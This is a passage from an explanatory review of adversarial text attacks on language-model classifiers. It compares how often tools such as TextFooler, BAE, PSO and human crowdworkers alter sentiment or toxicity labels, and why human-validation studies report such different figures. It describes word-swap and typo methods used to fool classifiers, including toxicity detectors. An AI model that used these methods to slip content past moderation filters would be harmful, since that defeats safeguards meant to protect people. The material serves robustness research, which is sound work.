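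Ordinary test sentences leave little room for improvement. *TextReasoningBench* (2026) reports accuracies of 94% to 95% for a large language model on SST-2, about the same as the best models of 2021. *aiXamine* (2025) used a broader set of robustness tests and found that larger models lost much of their advantage on altered prompts. DeepSeek Chat had the highest average score, 67. Two small Qwen models trained on DeepSeek's reasoning averaged only 8 and scored zero on some tests, possibly because they did not answer in the expected format.

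*Decomposed Trust* (2025) uses a successor called AdvGLUE++, whose altered texts were generated with TextBugger, TextFooler and PSO. It subtracts a model's accuracy on the altered texts from its accuracy on the originals. As with invalid triggers, if an edit changes the correct label, a model that gives the new correct label is marked wrong.

### Typos that seemed to change the sentiment

*TCAB* (Asthana, Xie and colleagues, 2022) collected 1.5 million successful attacks on BERT, RoBERTa and the similar model XLNet, mainly to train programs to recognise attacks. The best programs distinguished altered texts from originals with about 92% accuracy, compared with 69% for human readers, but the programs had trained on examples from the same attacks.

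To check the labels, five online workers rated each of 5,581 altered texts from 1 to 5, either from negative to positive or from harmless to toxic. A text counted as keeping its label if its median rating was on the same side of 3 as the original label. Overall, 68% of the texts kept their labels, with about 81% doing so on each of three datasets of abusive comments but 48% to 52% on three sentiment datasets.

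Abuse may survive an attack better because it is often repetitive. In one comment, TextBugger turned "moron" into "moon", but the comment also called people fools. The scoring helped too, because Asthana and colleagues attacked only toxic comments, so a worker who rated everything as toxic would have confirmed every label.

The sentiment figures are suspiciously low. One attack in the collection makes small spelling changes, such as "amateurish" to "amateirish", which still reads as criticism. By this measure, the attack kept the label of only 61% of SST-2 texts and 50% of full IMDB film reviews. Replacing letters with look-alikes kept the label of 54% and 35%, respectively. Ebrahimi and colleagues found that letter edits lowered readers' accuracy by less than two points, so much of the loss here probably comes from the rating procedure.

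One likely cause is that a median rating of exactly 3 counted as a lost label on these two datasets, so a lukewarm review could count as having lost its label even if it was never edited. The workers did not rate the unaltered texts, so their ratings don't show how often this happens.

Some examples are still plainly invalid. IGA changed "the acting is amateurish" to "the acting is enthusiastic", and BAE changed "dissatisfied with the movie" to "satisfied with the movie". Only 31% of BAE's examples on SST-2 kept their label, the lowest share of any attack. BAE also did poorly with Dyrmishi and colleagues' readers.

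### People in the role of the attacker

If the algorithms' word swaps are poor, people might do better. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) had 43 crowdworkers attack a RoBERTa classifier on 170 IMDB reviews. The workers could replace single words but not add or delete any, and they had to preserve the meaning and grammar. After every change, they saw the classifier's new confidence, and colours marked the words that most influenced the classifier.

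Other readers then rated the results for sentiment and naturalness. The table also covers four automatic attacks on the same reviews. Its last two columns include only successful examples, and the query counts include only those that kept their sentiment.

| Attacker | Success rate | Sentiment kept | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 49% | 58% | 11 |
| Genetic attack (faster version) | 38% | 86% | 3,558 |
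| BAE | 43% | 82% | 293 |
| TextFooler | 99% | 93% | 515 |
| PSO | 100% | 82% | 140,956 |

The workers did much worse than every algorithm at keeping the sentiment. Multiplying the first two columns gives a rough estimate of the share of reviews that produced a valid example, which is 28% for the workers and 92% for TextFooler. Among successful examples that kept their sentiment, the workers' examples did not differ significantly in naturalness from those of any algorithm.

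People needed far fewer queries. Mozes and colleagues conclude that humans reach similar quality much more efficiently, but 58% is not similar to 93%. The query count leaves out the queries used to produce the coloured highlights, and nobody tested the algorithms with a limit of 11 queries.

The restriction to careful word swaps seems to have limited the workers' success. The same workers fooled the classifier 86% of the time when they could ignore meaning and grammar, and 80% of the time when they wrote adversarial reviews from scratch.

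People have this freedom when they write a dataset to fool a model. For ANLI, annotators write sentences that the current model gets wrong, researchers train a stronger model on those sentences, and the annotators then try to fool the new model. All six models in the AdvGLUE table scored far lower on these human-written examples than on typos. In one human-written example, the premise describes a Slovakian fashion model who twice appeared on the cover of *Vogue Italia*, and the hypothesis is that she lives in Italy. The correct label is neutral, but the attacked models predicted contradiction.

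Such problems avoid the main weakness of automatic edits because an annotator writes and labels a new text, so there is no old label to preserve. But the scores measure how hard the problems are. They can't show whether a small change to an easy text would flip the model's answer, because that requires an original and an altered version. ANLI has since become an ordinary benchmark, and *Dispersion Loss Counteracts Embedding Condensation and Improves Generalization in Small Language Models* (2026) uses it alongside tests of reading and general knowledge.

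### Why the figures for TextFooler differ so much

Five studies asked people about the sentiment of TextFooler's examples, and each had its own rule for when a label had survived:

- **93%**, Mozes and colleagues, on IMDB. The average rating had to be on the original side of neutral, and texts rated exactly neutral did not count.
- **92%**, Jin and colleagues, on film-review sentences. Readers' labels for the original and altered versions had to agree.
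- **86%**, Dyrmishi and colleagues, on short reviews. A reader had to choose between positive and negative.
- **43%**, Asthana and colleagues, on SST-2. The median of five ratings had to be on the original side, and neutral counted as a lost label.
- **37%**, Wang and colleagues, on the SST-2 examples that passed their automatic filters. At least four of five people had to choose the original label.

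How unclear texts are counted can explain part of the gap. Suppose that out of 100 altered reviews, 60 clearly keep their sentiment, 10 clearly reverse it and 30 are unclear. Leaving out the unclear reviews gives 60 out of 70, or 86%. If readers must choose a sentiment and guess at random on the unclear reviews, about 75% appear to keep their label. If readers can answer "neutral" and that counts as losing the label, the figure is 60%. The four-of-five rule gives about 66%, since five readers who guess will sometimes agree by chance.

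Review length is unlikely to be the main reason. It could explain the 93% on IMDB, since a long review has many other sentences that reveal the writer's opinion, but Asthana and colleagues found only 41% with the same dataset and attack.

The three high figures come from studies in which people also judged unaltered texts under the same conditions. In Mozes and colleagues' study, ratings of unaltered reviews correlated at 0.89 with the official labels, so the readers could clearly do the task. The studies behind the two low figures had no such check, and Wang and colleagues' examples had also gone through a transfer filter that tends to favour invalid ones. For TextFooler on reviews, the high figures are therefore more credible estimates of how often an altered review keeps its original label. They don't apply to attacks such as BAE and CLARE, which did badly even in a study that included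 unaltered texts.
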